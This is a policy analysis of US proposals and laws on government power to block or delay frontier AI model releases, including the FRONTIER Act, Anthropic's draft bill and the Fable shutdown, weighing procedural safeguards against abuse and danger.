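OpenAI proposed a different arrangement the same month. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, reproduces the plan and examines it line by line. Once CAISI had enough experts, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes, but not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model and would publish CAISI's findings with its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Private assessors certified by CAISI would also examine the largest developers periodically.

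The plan gives officials far fewer ways to punish a company. A biased evaluator could write an unfair report, but the developer could answer it publicly and keep selling. Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim, but she objects that the plan protects too little against the worst dangers. A company could still release a model after a warning was published, and making it pay damages afterwards wouldn't undo a harm such as a pandemic.

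Khan is also right to worry about the deadline rule, which lets companies release models without a government evaluation if CAISI is too busy to test them in time. If three companies finish models in the same month and CAISI can test only one before the deadline, the other two can be released without an evaluation. Officials could even choose to test a critic's model and let a friendly company's deadline pass. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission, or funding that matches the workload. A House draft bill implies about $100 million a year, ten times CAISI's budget, though she expects salaries and secure facilities to cost more than computing.

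Khan also questions the need for private assessors. Governments use certified outside firms when there are too many products for officials to check, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers could start sooner and work more closely with classified evidence, and the companies wouldn't pay them. But when Khan argues that these testers would be independent, she mainly means independent of the companies. CAISI's experience since June suggests that government testers also need protection from the White House, so it would be risky to rely on them alone.

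It would be safer for government and private evaluators to both test each frontier model and publish their findings separately, with as few redactions as possible. A president who wanted to block a harmless model would then have to contradict the private evaluators as well as pressure the government's, and a company that hired a lenient evaluator would risk embarrassment if the government's report disagreed. Two evaluations cost more than one, but with only a handful of developers, the expense would be small compared with that of training the models.

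OpenAI's plan gives the public no power to stop a release, so somebody other than the testers would need that power. Keeping it separate might also help the testers legally, since after *Slaughter* Congress has a better chance of protecting officials from being fired by the president if they only test and report. But if the testers could force a company to hand over its model, a court might still decide that they were exercising executive power, so the law might have to leave that demand to an official whom the president can fire.

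## What limits can a law place on the power to block a model?

A law can limit the reasons for blocking a model, the proof officials need, how long a block lasts, and which other powers officials can use instead. Each limit makes some abuse harder, but many also make it harder to stop a dangerous model. Legislators also have to decide whether a model stays available while a court considers the evidence. The best compromise is probably to let an official block a model immediately, but only for a couple of weeks unless a judge extends the block.

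### Proposals in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on blocking frontier models, but it had several proposals to choose from. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aeroplanes and argues that the government should be able to stop or reverse the release of any model that fails safety tests. He would confine this power to the four dangers that Anthropic wants outside evaluators to examine, including hacking and biological weapons. He also wants "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic's framework, published with the essay in June, offers several such measures, which legislators can combine as they like.

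The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft that the Cato Institute calls GAAIA, short for the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the draft. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, two from each party, introduced the bill on July 23, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

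In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to a few congressional offices. Nobody in Congress had introduced it, and the company soon promised to rewrite part of it.

A Senate bill is also on hold. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, citing the news outlet Punchbowl, reports that disagreements with Anthropic delayed it. The company wanted public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power". Judges normally issue injunctions, so even this power would probably have been narrower than the one Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used against Fable.

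| | Anthropic's framework (June), strictest options | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft bill (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders a block | A court, or possibly the agency for a short time in an emergency | The commerce secretary | A federal court |
| Grounds | One of four stated violations | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Length | Left to legislators | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | 45 days |
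| How a court treats the official's view | Left to legislators | Overturns a final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful | Gives it no deference |

### A closed list of dangers

A law can limit officials by listing every danger that justifies a block. The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines catastrophic risk much as California and New York do, with the same casualty and damage figures and three sources of danger: help with weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes, and loss of control. Help with a weapon counts only if it isn't publicly available.

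An official who disliked a chatbot's answers about an election couldn't call them a catastrophic risk under this definition, because it doesn't include persuasion or misinformation. Adding either would take a new law.

But a closed list can miss a danger that nobody foresaw. For example, the act doesn't count falling share prices as property damage, so a model that caused a stock-market crash might not qualify, however much investors lost.

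The minimum of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage may also be too high. California chose it to define the risks that developers must report on. The federal proposals would use it to decide when the government may stop a model, so officials couldn't block one whose worst likely accident would kill 40 people. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, accepts that it is "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

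Some of the FRONTIER Act's wording is open to argument. The Act defines an "imminent" risk only as one that is "present or impending". It also excludes information that people can already get from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. This exclusion wouldn't cover Anthropic's main defence of Fable, which was that rival models could find the same software flaws. But the company could argue that help from a rival's public chatbot is "publicly available" and so falls outside the definition.

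Under the act, officials could raise the compute threshold above 10^26 operations but not lower it, and a change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. This prevents officials from extending the act to a critic's smaller model, but it also means that only Congress could respond if smaller models became dangerous.

### Stated violations

The strictest version of Anthropic's framework would let an agency act only on missing reports, a defective evaluation or a reported risk of catastrophe, not on its own opinion of a model. The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use.

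This would stop an official from blocking a model on a hunch, but it would also stop an official who had good secret evidence. Suppose the evaluator reported no significant risk, and the National Security Agency then learned that foreign spies had found a way past the model's safeguards. The agency would have to find fault with that evaluation or wait for a new one.

A hostile official could also delay a critic's next model over a missing report. A legislature could prevent this by allowing only fines for missing paperwork.

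Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to keep more authority. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* sets six minimum conditions for a federal law:

1. Developers don't set the safety standards alone.
2. The standards are mandatory, and the government has the final say over them.
3. Models pass substantive, transparent evaluations.
4. A "fair and clearly defined procedure" exists for restricting or pausing dangerous models.
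5. Independent reviewers check that developers meet the standards.
6. Federal law overrides state law only narrowly, and only if the other conditions are met.

ARI says the consequences of breaking the rules shouldn't depend on "political whims", but also that no arrangement of private reviewers can replace the government's authority to act. These positions are compatible if officials can act without an evaluator's permission but must prove their case to a judge. The six conditions don't specify who must prove what.

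### Equal treatment and viewpoint

Anthropic's framework also suggests that an agency should hold "all covered models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards". The agency couldn't favour or punish a developer for anything unrelated to the listed risks or the model's evaluation record, so it couldn't punish a company for its politics or its model's opinions. If an official wrote to a developer asking for an "attitude fix", like the one suggested in the Fable dispute, the developer could use the letter in court as evidence of unequal treatment.

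The rule works best when several models have similar abilities. It gives little protection to the most capable model, which has no equal and is the one officials are most likely to worry about. Even a developer with close competitors would need those competitors' test results to prove that officials had treated it differently. Those results contain trade secrets, so a judge might have to examine them privately.

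The Cato Institute proposes a related limit, requiring GAAIA's safety standards to be content-neutral. It fears that heavy penalties and aggressive audits would otherwise push developers to make their models refuse lawful requests. Its proposal allows for a short list of catastrophic harms. This exception is necessary because testing whether a model gives dangerous advice about viruses requires reading the advice.

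The FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders has no equal-treatment rule and no ban on considering viewpoint. The First Amendment would still apply, but the developer would have to prove the government's motive, as Anthropic had to in its cases against the Pentagon.

### Written reasons, deadlines and expiry dates

The FRONTIER Act relies more on procedure. The commerce secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explained in writing why the danger was too urgent for that. His first order would be provisional and would take effect as soon as the developer received it.

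The order would have to describe the source of the danger "with reasonable particularity" and state what would end the block. If the developer could fix the problem, the order would have to say how. Congress would receive a copy within three days. In June, by contrast, Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

Written reasons make it harder for officials to change their justification later. When they offer a new argument in court, as the government did in the Pentagon case, a judge can compare it with the reasons in the original order.

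The act's requirements have gaps, however. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, but not provisional ones. He would have to prepare a technical assessment before making a final order only if the department had already published relevant testing methods, so the department could avoid this duty by never publishing them.

Deadlines and expiry dates stop officials from holding back a model just by prolonging a review. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the secretary couldn't issue another on the same facts. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new written finding based on the facts at that time. A developer could also ask him to lift the order, and he would have to answer within 14 days.

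But the act doesn't limit the number of renewals. Unless an order said otherwise, it would cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. Without this rule, a developer could make a trivial change and release the model again. But developers can use one model to help train the next, so a single order could delay a company's future products too.

### Should a judge approve the block first?

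Anthropic's October draft would let a court decide whether to block a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the same casualty and damage figures. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that a court order would last 45 days.

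This is the strongest protection against a hostile official, who could no longer take a model offline by signing a letter. But safety advocates think it would leave the government too weak. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public.

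Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway, because the department would be trying to prove a catastrophic risk. But mentioning only one side could change the outcome of a close case, and Congress could fix this by adding a sentence.

Calvin also thinks the draft could make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. It would override some state laws on AI safety and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Fewer officials could then punish a developer, but nobody could step in if the federal government ignored a real danger.

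Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Officials then couldn't use such standards against a company, but only Congress could update the rules as AI changed. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would license evaluators and let the department regulate them.

Cimino replied that Anthropic wants courts to act as quickly as they do in workplace or chemical emergencies. He called the power to halt a model "substantial" and said the law should guard against its abuse, but he accepted that the standard of proof can't be so high that nobody uses the power. He also said Anthropic would revise the language on state laws.

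Mowshowitz thinks workplace emergencies are a poor comparison, because a mistake with a frontier model could be impossible to undo. He argues that the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards. He notes that the government already did this with Fable, so a formal procedure with a quick court challenge would be an improvement. He takes the risk of abuse seriously but thinks Anthropic put its business interests first. That may be partly true, but Anthropic had also just seen how easily one official could shut down its best models.

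The law on workplace emergencies is closer to Mowshowitz's position than the disagreement suggests. The US labor secretary can ask a judge to restrain an imminent danger without first notifying the employer, but an order issued without notice lasts at most five days. The judge can act very quickly by hearing only one side, and the employer soon gets a chance to reply because the order is so short.

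Anthropic's June framework had included a similar option. If catastrophic risk was imminent, an agency could impose a temporary remedy, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. This would protect the public better than the October draft and still prevent an official from keeping a model offline indefinitely.

### Other ways to stop a release

To stop officials from avoiding its limits by using another power, the FRONTIER Act makes its procedure the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed because of such a risk.

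Lutnick might still have been able to use export controls against Fable by saying he was worried about foreign military intelligence rather than an imminent catastrophe. But the clause also covers restrictions based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk. Anthropic could have answered that officials feared foreign spies mainly because the spies might use the model for a major cyberattack.

Accounts of Anthropic's October draft are hard to reconcile on whether other officials could still block a model. Stanciuc reports that the draft bars every other agency and official from suspending one. But Cimino said that the draft's blocking power doesn't replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If officials could still use those powers, an official who expected to lose in court could send another "is informed" letter instead of using the draft's process.

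The Cato Institute wants Congress to restrict every executive power that officials could use against AI developers, including export controls, tariffs and emergency declarations. Banning the use of these powers completely would go too far, because export controls have legitimate uses, such as keeping dangerous model weights from a hostile army. Congress could instead require the same evidence, expiry date and court review whenever an official uses any power to take a model offline.

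These limits do less to prevent jawboning. GAAIA would only have required the commerce secretary to study it, and the FRONTIER Act doesn't require even a study. The Cato Institute suggests requiring officials to publish their relevant communications with AI companies, except for classified and private information. Within a week of GAAIA's release, Senators Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden introduced a separate bill on jawboning, the JAWBONE Act.

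A disclosure rule might have revealed which changes officials wanted OpenAI to make to GPT-5.6. But if the rule covered only written messages, officials could make their requests by phone, and they could classify anything embarrassing. Congress could require them to record every request to delay or restrict a model, including those made by phone, and send the record to a congressional committee within a few days. Publishing the record later would give the developer time to fix any security flaw described in it.

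The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause might also apply to informal requests, because it covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of "conditioning" a model's release. But its main remedy is to make the action unenforceable, which an informal request already is. The developer could still ask a court to stop the pressure, but few companies would want to sue the officials who will review their next model.

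### A disputed test under two bills

Suppose a company called Larch has publicly criticised the commerce secretary. In government tests, Larch's new model takes over a copy of a hospital network in 3 of 50 attempts. Larch's evaluator, using a different harness, gets no successes in 50 attempts. Even if both setups were equally good, all three successes would occur in the government's tests about 12 percent of the time, so the difference could be luck. On March 1 the secretary decides he wants the model offline.

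| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The secretary issues a provisional order and the model goes offline | The department petitions a court and the model stays online |
| Who hears the case first | The secretary or an officer he chooses | A federal judge |
| What the government must show | "Adequate evidence" for its order | An imminent catastrophic risk, with no deference to its view |
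| Deadline | April 1, if Larch requests a hearing on March 2 | Depends on how fast the court acts |
| If the court is slow | The model can stay offline | The model stays online |

Under the FRONTIER Act, Larch would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from receiving the request to decide. Larch could see all the information the secretary had relied on, so it could challenge the harness and the number of attempts, but it wouldn't automatically get its rivals' results.

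If the secretary upheld his own order on April 1, he could issue a final order the same day, and it would last until June 30 unless he renewed it. Larch could then sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court would have to set a schedule within ten days, but it would have no deadline for a ruling. It could overturn the order only if the order was arbitrary or unlawful. Three successful attacks on a hospital network might well be enough to defend the order, even if the secretary had wanted an excuse to punish Larch.

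Larch might not be able to bring a retaliation claim before April. The act bars courts from reviewing provisional orders, except on claims that the emergency section, or the secretary's structure or authority under the act, is unconstitutional. That exception doesn't clearly cover a claim that one order punished a company for its speech. Judges are reluctant to read a law as closing the courts to constitutional claims, so they might hear this one anyway. But Larch could lose time arguing over whether they can, whereas Anthropic won its first injunction against the Pentagon in 17 days.

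Larch would be much better off under the October draft. The department would have to convince a judge that the risk was imminent, despite the conflicting tests. If it couldn't, the model would stay online. The secretary's dislike of Larch would also matter less, because a judge would make the decision.

If the danger is real, the same procedure could be disastrous. Suppose the judge takes ten days to order a block. In June, the UK AI Security Institute's testers needed only about two days to make substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable. Attackers working at a similar pace could have more than a week to use Larch's model against real hospitals. If Larch had published the weights, an order on March 11 would come too late.

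Blocking a model before a judge rules can make sense even when the evidence is uncertain. In the earlier example of 100 models, about a third of those that failed a single test were dangerous. If Larch's model is equally likely to be dangerous, blocking it first is worthwhile when leaving a dangerous model online until the ruling would do more than twice as much harm as keeping a safe one offline for the same period. That is likely for a model that can attack hospitals. But this justifies only a short block before a judge reviews the evidence, not the month or more that the FRONTIER Act allows.

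Aviation law offers a better arrangement, and it fits Amodei's comparison with aeroplanes. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's certificate immediately in an emergency. The airline has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must answer that question within five days and decide the full appeal within 60.

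For Larch, a similar law could let the secretary block the model on March 1 but require him to give a judge his evidence by March 3. The block would end on March 15 unless the judge found the evidence serious enough to continue it. If the judge needed more time, the law could allow one short extension after a first look at the test results. The block on a dangerous model then wouldn't automatically lapse because the court was busy, and the secretary still couldn't keep a safe model offline just by waiting.

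The judge might also continue only part of the block. The FRONTIER Act already allows an order to cover particular users, uses or "channels of access". For example, the judge could let Larch offer the model to customers on its own servers, where Larch can still switch it off, while taking longer to decide whether Larch may publish the weights.

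## Is it safer to have no threshold law at all?

A legislature could refuse to create a power to block AI models, rather than create one and restrain it with judges, deadlines and expiry dates. Opponents of threshold laws think officials would abuse the power whatever the limits. Supporters reply that, without a threshold law, officials will still stop models they fear by using older laws that restrain them less. In 2026 the US government took two models offline and delayed a third without any threshold law, so the lack of one didn't protect developers. But a new law would have protected them only if it had replaced the older powers instead of adding to them.

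### The case for punishing harmful uses

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, has long defended "permissionless innovation". According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he would let people experiment with a technology unless it poses a concrete, near-term threat, and would use targeted laws against specific abuses. Encode AI quotes him describing American technology law as "ex-post and responsive in character", meaning it penalises companies after their products cause harm.

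Under this approach, a hacker who used a model to attack a hospital would face prosecution, and the hospital could sue the developer if it had been careless. Nobody would need permission to release the model. The case against requiring permission, parts of which Thierer shares with analysts at the Cato Institute and the American Enterprise Institute, has four premises:

1. Officials who can approve or reject models will favour their allies and punish their critics.
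2. Large firms can afford an approval process more easily than small ones, so it protects them from competition.
3. Once a government has this power, it will extend it to more models and more purposes.
4. Courts can deal with harm by punishing people who misuse models and making careless companies pay.

Licensing agencies sometimes become political. Brendan Carr made his threat over Jimmy Kimmel as head of an agency with a detailed statute and fixed terms, so a law doesn't prevent this. The evidence that such powers always grow is weaker. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an indefinite pause on AI development, a Department of Artificial Intelligence and prison terms of up to 20 years. Thierer and a colleague attacked the bill in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). But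 India dropped its permission rule after two weeks, and California replaced its vetoed 2024 bill with a milder law.

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, adds that officials can't certify a model the way they certify a drug. A drug's chemistry is fixed, but a model can respond to an almost endless range of requests, and even its developer can't predict all its mistakes. This is a good objection to a certificate of general safety, but a weaker one to a threshold for a single dangerous ability, because a tester can find out whether a model takes over a test network without predicting everything else it might do.

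Supporters of this approach still want companies to act against misuse. Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that firms selling access to models can prevent misuse at the lowest cost, because they see new accounts, payments and patterns of requests long before a regulator could. He cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, so a company might need to connect many accounts to notice the copying. Nobody can monitor the use of a model in this way once its weights are published.

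### The case that officials will improvise

The opposing argument starts from what governments do in a crisis:

1. A government that believes a model is dangerous will act, whether or not it has a law for that purpose.
2. Without such a law, officials will use emergency, trade or purchasing powers written for something else.
3. Those powers have fewer limits than a threshold law could have.

On May 21, 2026, President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on voluntary model reviews about three hours before the ceremony. David Sacks, his former AI czar, had called him that morning, reportedly to pass on worries that voluntary reviews could turn into a licensing requirement. Five days later, *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) accepted that risk but warned that without an orderly process, a White House under pressure would overreach when a dangerous model arrived.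 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent his order to Anthropic 17 days after that warning.

The prediction was impressive, but it doesn't show that signing the order in May would have helped. Trump signed a revised version on June 2, and Lutnick acted anyway. The agencies had 60 days to design the review, so even if Trump had signed on May 21, their deadline would have been July 20, almost six weeks after Fable's launch.

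Just Security explains that the White House couldn't lawfully have created a mandatory licence without statutory authority. Officials who wanted to stop Fable therefore had to rely on an existing statute, and The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* suggests that they used the only means available. Lutnick then settled the matter privately, and the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that this left the next company without guidance.

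Some longstanding opponents of licensing concluded that the White House's informal process was worse than the system they had feared. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, dislikes the Food and Drug Administration's approval process and thinks officials have used it politically, but he considers the White House's process worse. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that even the administration didn't seem to know what would satisfy it. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes his prediction that officials would refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard. That was too pessimistic, because Fable and GPT-5.6 both reached the public in early July, before the government had finished its framework.

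Two days after the shutdown, Chilson and Thierer (2026) also asked Congress to act. In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, they called for a "balanced statutory framework" with clear standards, transparent procedures and civilian control, but still opposed requiring licences before release. Both camps therefore want Congress to limit officials' discretion, and they disagree mostly about whether a law should include a power to block models.

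### What would a statute have changed?

If Congress had passed a threshold law but left export controls alone, Lutnick would have had two ways to stop Fable instead of one, and could have chosen whichever required less evidence. A clause making the new procedure exclusive would help, but the president would have to sign away some of his own discretion or Congress would have to override his veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026) expects any bill to need the approval of an administration that prefers light regulation. A president with that preference might reject limits on himself as well as heavy duties for companies.

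A statute might also have led to more interventions. The shutdown of Anthropic's models lasted 18 days and GPT-5.6's limited preview lasted 13, for a total of 31 days. If companies release 20 frontier models a year, a law that held every new model for 30 days would produce 600 days of holds a year. If it held only models that failed a test, and a fifth of them failed, it would produce 120. Each day of these holds would probably do less damage than a day under a surprise order, because companies could plan for them and their rivals would face the same ones, but the total burden could still be larger.

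A statute would also have made the interventions easier to defend. Anthropic couldn't have argued that online access isn't an export if Congress had written a law to cover it. This would be an advantage if the danger were real, but it would also help an official using the danger as an excuse.

Europe offers some evidence that a threshold law doesn't automatically lead to drastic orders. From August 2026, the European Commission could recall models, but by early December it had publicly used only requests for information. The comparison is weak because the powers were new and the Commission had less reason to act after Washington had pressed for better safeguards.

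### Do the companies proposing thresholds benefit?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control, often because companies have helped write rules that hurt their rivals. Sacks has accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Lyons recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing system in 2023. Lyons doesn't doubt Altman's sincerity, but expects licences to reduce the number of competitors.

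The shutdown complicated this charge. Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous models, and SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?* that the company got what it had requested. Chilson and Thierer thought Anthropic might see the order as a partial victory, because it set a precedent for blocking a model and the government could later replace the improvised order with a formal licence. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* makes a similar forecast.

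Anthropic's later conduct doesn't fit the forecast well, because its October draft bill would have given a judge, rather than an official, the power to block models. A company that benefits from a rule can still be right about the danger, so its motives are a reason to examine its evidence rather than ignore it.

A threshold law's effect on small firms depends on what it requires and which companies it covers. If a review costs $20 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04 percent of it, while one with $100 million spends 20 percent. A revenue threshold like California's exempts the smaller company, even though its model may be dangerous.

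The advantage over developers that publish their weights is harder to remove. Leicht notes in *Locked Down* that the administration accepted Fable because separate classifiers would block dangerous requests. Downloaded models can run without classifiers, so a law requiring them would exclude open-weight rivals of every size. Stout warns that restrictions on open models would give a few American firms a protected market.

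But improvised power also favours large firms, because they can reach the officials who use it. Neil Chilson, Thierer's co-author, told Bloomberg Government that companies would spend their time competing for political favours (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). Sacks's call to Trump shows how much one conversation can change. A start-up has more influence over a public rule, which it can comment on, than over a phone call to the president.

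### Did critics of earlier rules accept later interventions?

The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz cited President Biden's AI policy as one reason they supported Trump in 2024. Andreessen said Biden's approach would bring "tyranny far beyond anything even imagined" by the century's Communists and Fascists, according to Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate*. Biden's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary. After the Trump administration restricted Fable and GPT-5.6, Techdirt found no public sign that either investor regretted supporting Trump.

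Techdirt is openly hostile to both men, and silence doesn't necessarily mean approval. Sacks is a clearer example. In May he helped stop a voluntary review because it might become a licence, then in June he defended an order that imposed a licence. He could reply that the order dealt with a specific flaw, whereas the review would have affected every leading model. But the order required permission to serve foreigners everywhere, which went well beyond fixing that flaw.

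Other critics were consistent. Chilson, Thierer and Londoño opposed the rules Anthropic wanted and also condemned the Fable order. Some opponents' inconsistency doesn't make their original warning wrong, and the events of June arguably confirmed it.

### What did the interventions cost?

Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers recover much of a model's training cost in its first few months, before rivals catch up. If that period lasts four months, Fable's 18 days offline used up about 15 percent of it. Ball also thinks nobody would build $100 billion data centres to serve only the companies that Washington approves. He had a stake in the issue by July, when Stout described him as an OpenAI executive, but his reasoning is sound.

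Investors noticed the risk. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Ban Forces AI Investors to Reckon With Political Risk* (2026) called the order an unprecedented intervention in a leading AI laboratory. Anthropic later warned in its share prospectus of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026), and said that government actions could reduce its revenue and drive away customers (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Companies routinely include such warnings (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows*, 2026), so they aren't proof of damage.

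The financial results don't show much lasting harm. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found that Anthropic's very fast growth slowed in the third quarter, but the shutdown fell almost entirely in the second, so any effect on third-quarter growth must have come from customers who stayed away afterwards. The company had $131 billion on hand. The Associated Press reported that in November it sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record. A start-up with one product might not have survived the same order.

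Customers responded mainly by looking for alternatives. *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) reports that more American businesses were discussing open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. *Dependence Day?* (French AI and Digital Council, 2026) treats the order as a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (Kerry, 2026) adds that the order undermined the administration's own plan to export American AI. Yet Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* finds that most European companies still chose suppliers for performance and price. Some spread the risk, as Siemens does by using American, European and Chinese models, though Raconteur doesn't show that the shutdown caused this.

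Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. She said the shutdown shortened the time they had before attackers caught up.

An anonymous legal expert told the same outlet that developers might stop sharing models with the government if it punished them based on tests it had got wrong. That mostly hasn't happened. Google and several other developers kept cooperating after the shutdown. According to reports cited by Techdirt, Meta was the exception, and the administration was furious that it wouldn't submit its models for review. Techdirt mentions no order against Meta. But continued cooperation is weak evidence of trust, because companies may also cooperate out of fear of an export order.

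### Preparing to regulate without regulating heavily

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose a middle course in which governments avoid heavy rules for now but spend almost without limit on preparing for them. They base this on the assumptions that AI as important as the Industrial Revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that its military uses will make some government oversight inevitable, and that competent agencies take years to build.

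Their plan includes developer reports, outside audits, whistleblower protections, better security for model weights and more money for CAISI, the government's testing body. It could also include a reserve corps of private experts for emergencies. Most of this would burden companies very little. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed during the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months.

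Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out any expansion of emergency powers because of the risk of abuse, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. They suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, and they rely on Congress and the White House to supervise agencies. That supervision looks weak after June, because the White House was itself involved in pressuring developers.

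The plan would have helped an honest official make a better decision about Fable. A larger CAISI might have quickly tested whether rival models could find the same flaws, as Anthropic later did. The plan would have done less to restrain a hostile official, because it adds no new emergency powers but leaves the existing ones in place. Winter and Bullock also want agencies to define "frontier model", since figures in a statute soon go out of date. They point out that DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of its R1 model, far below the $100 million threshold in California's vetoed bill. But letting agencies set the definition would also let officials choose which companies to cover.

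### When fear of abuse leaves a dangerous model available

Lyons sees Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos as proof that companies can regulate themselves. But Winter and Bullock note that releasing an equally capable model without warning would probably have been legal, so the public's safety depended on one company's choice. A competitor with less money or less caution might have chosen differently.

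Punishment afterwards may not change that choice. Suppose a company worth $20 billion expects to earn $1 billion from a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion in damage:

Expected damage: 0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion

Most the company can expect to pay: 0.01 × $20 billion = $0.2 billion

The release is profitable for the company even though the expected damage is five times its earnings. Criminal law has a similar gap, since prosecutors may never find the attacker or may find him in a country that won't extradite him. Punishing misuse works well for fraud and ordinary hacking, where courts can identify the culprit and compensate the victims, but it works poorly for a pandemic.

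Blocking American models has limits as well. In July the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which even sceptics consider roughly equal to the best public models of early 2026, according to Stout. An American order couldn't have recalled those weights. At best, blocking a domestic model gives defenders some months to repair their software, which helps only if they have access to the model themselves.

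A wrongful block is easier to reverse than the release of dangerous weights, but it can still do lasting harm. If developers learn to avoid criticising the government, they may keep doing so after the block ends, and nobody can count the criticisms they withhold.

### Facts that would favour each side

The case against a government power to block models would be stronger if a major developer refused a review, released a highly capable model and faced no retaliation. That would suggest that officials don't inevitably improvise controls when no law provides them. The case would also be stronger if Congress created an exclusive procedure and officials kept using export controls anyway, or if most holds under the new law fell on the government's critics. Evidence that lawsuits had made developers delay or repair dangerous models would strengthen it too, by showing that punishing harm can also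 prevent it.

Another surprise order under a general security law would strengthen the case for a statute, especially if a court accepted that online access to a model is an export, because every later president could then use that power without waiting for Congress. The strongest evidence would be a serious attack using a model that officials had known was dangerous but had no lawful way to stop. Evidence that doesn't depend on an attack may come from Europe over the next few years, if the Commission publishes enough of its decisions for outsiders to compare how it treats companies whose models pose similar risks.
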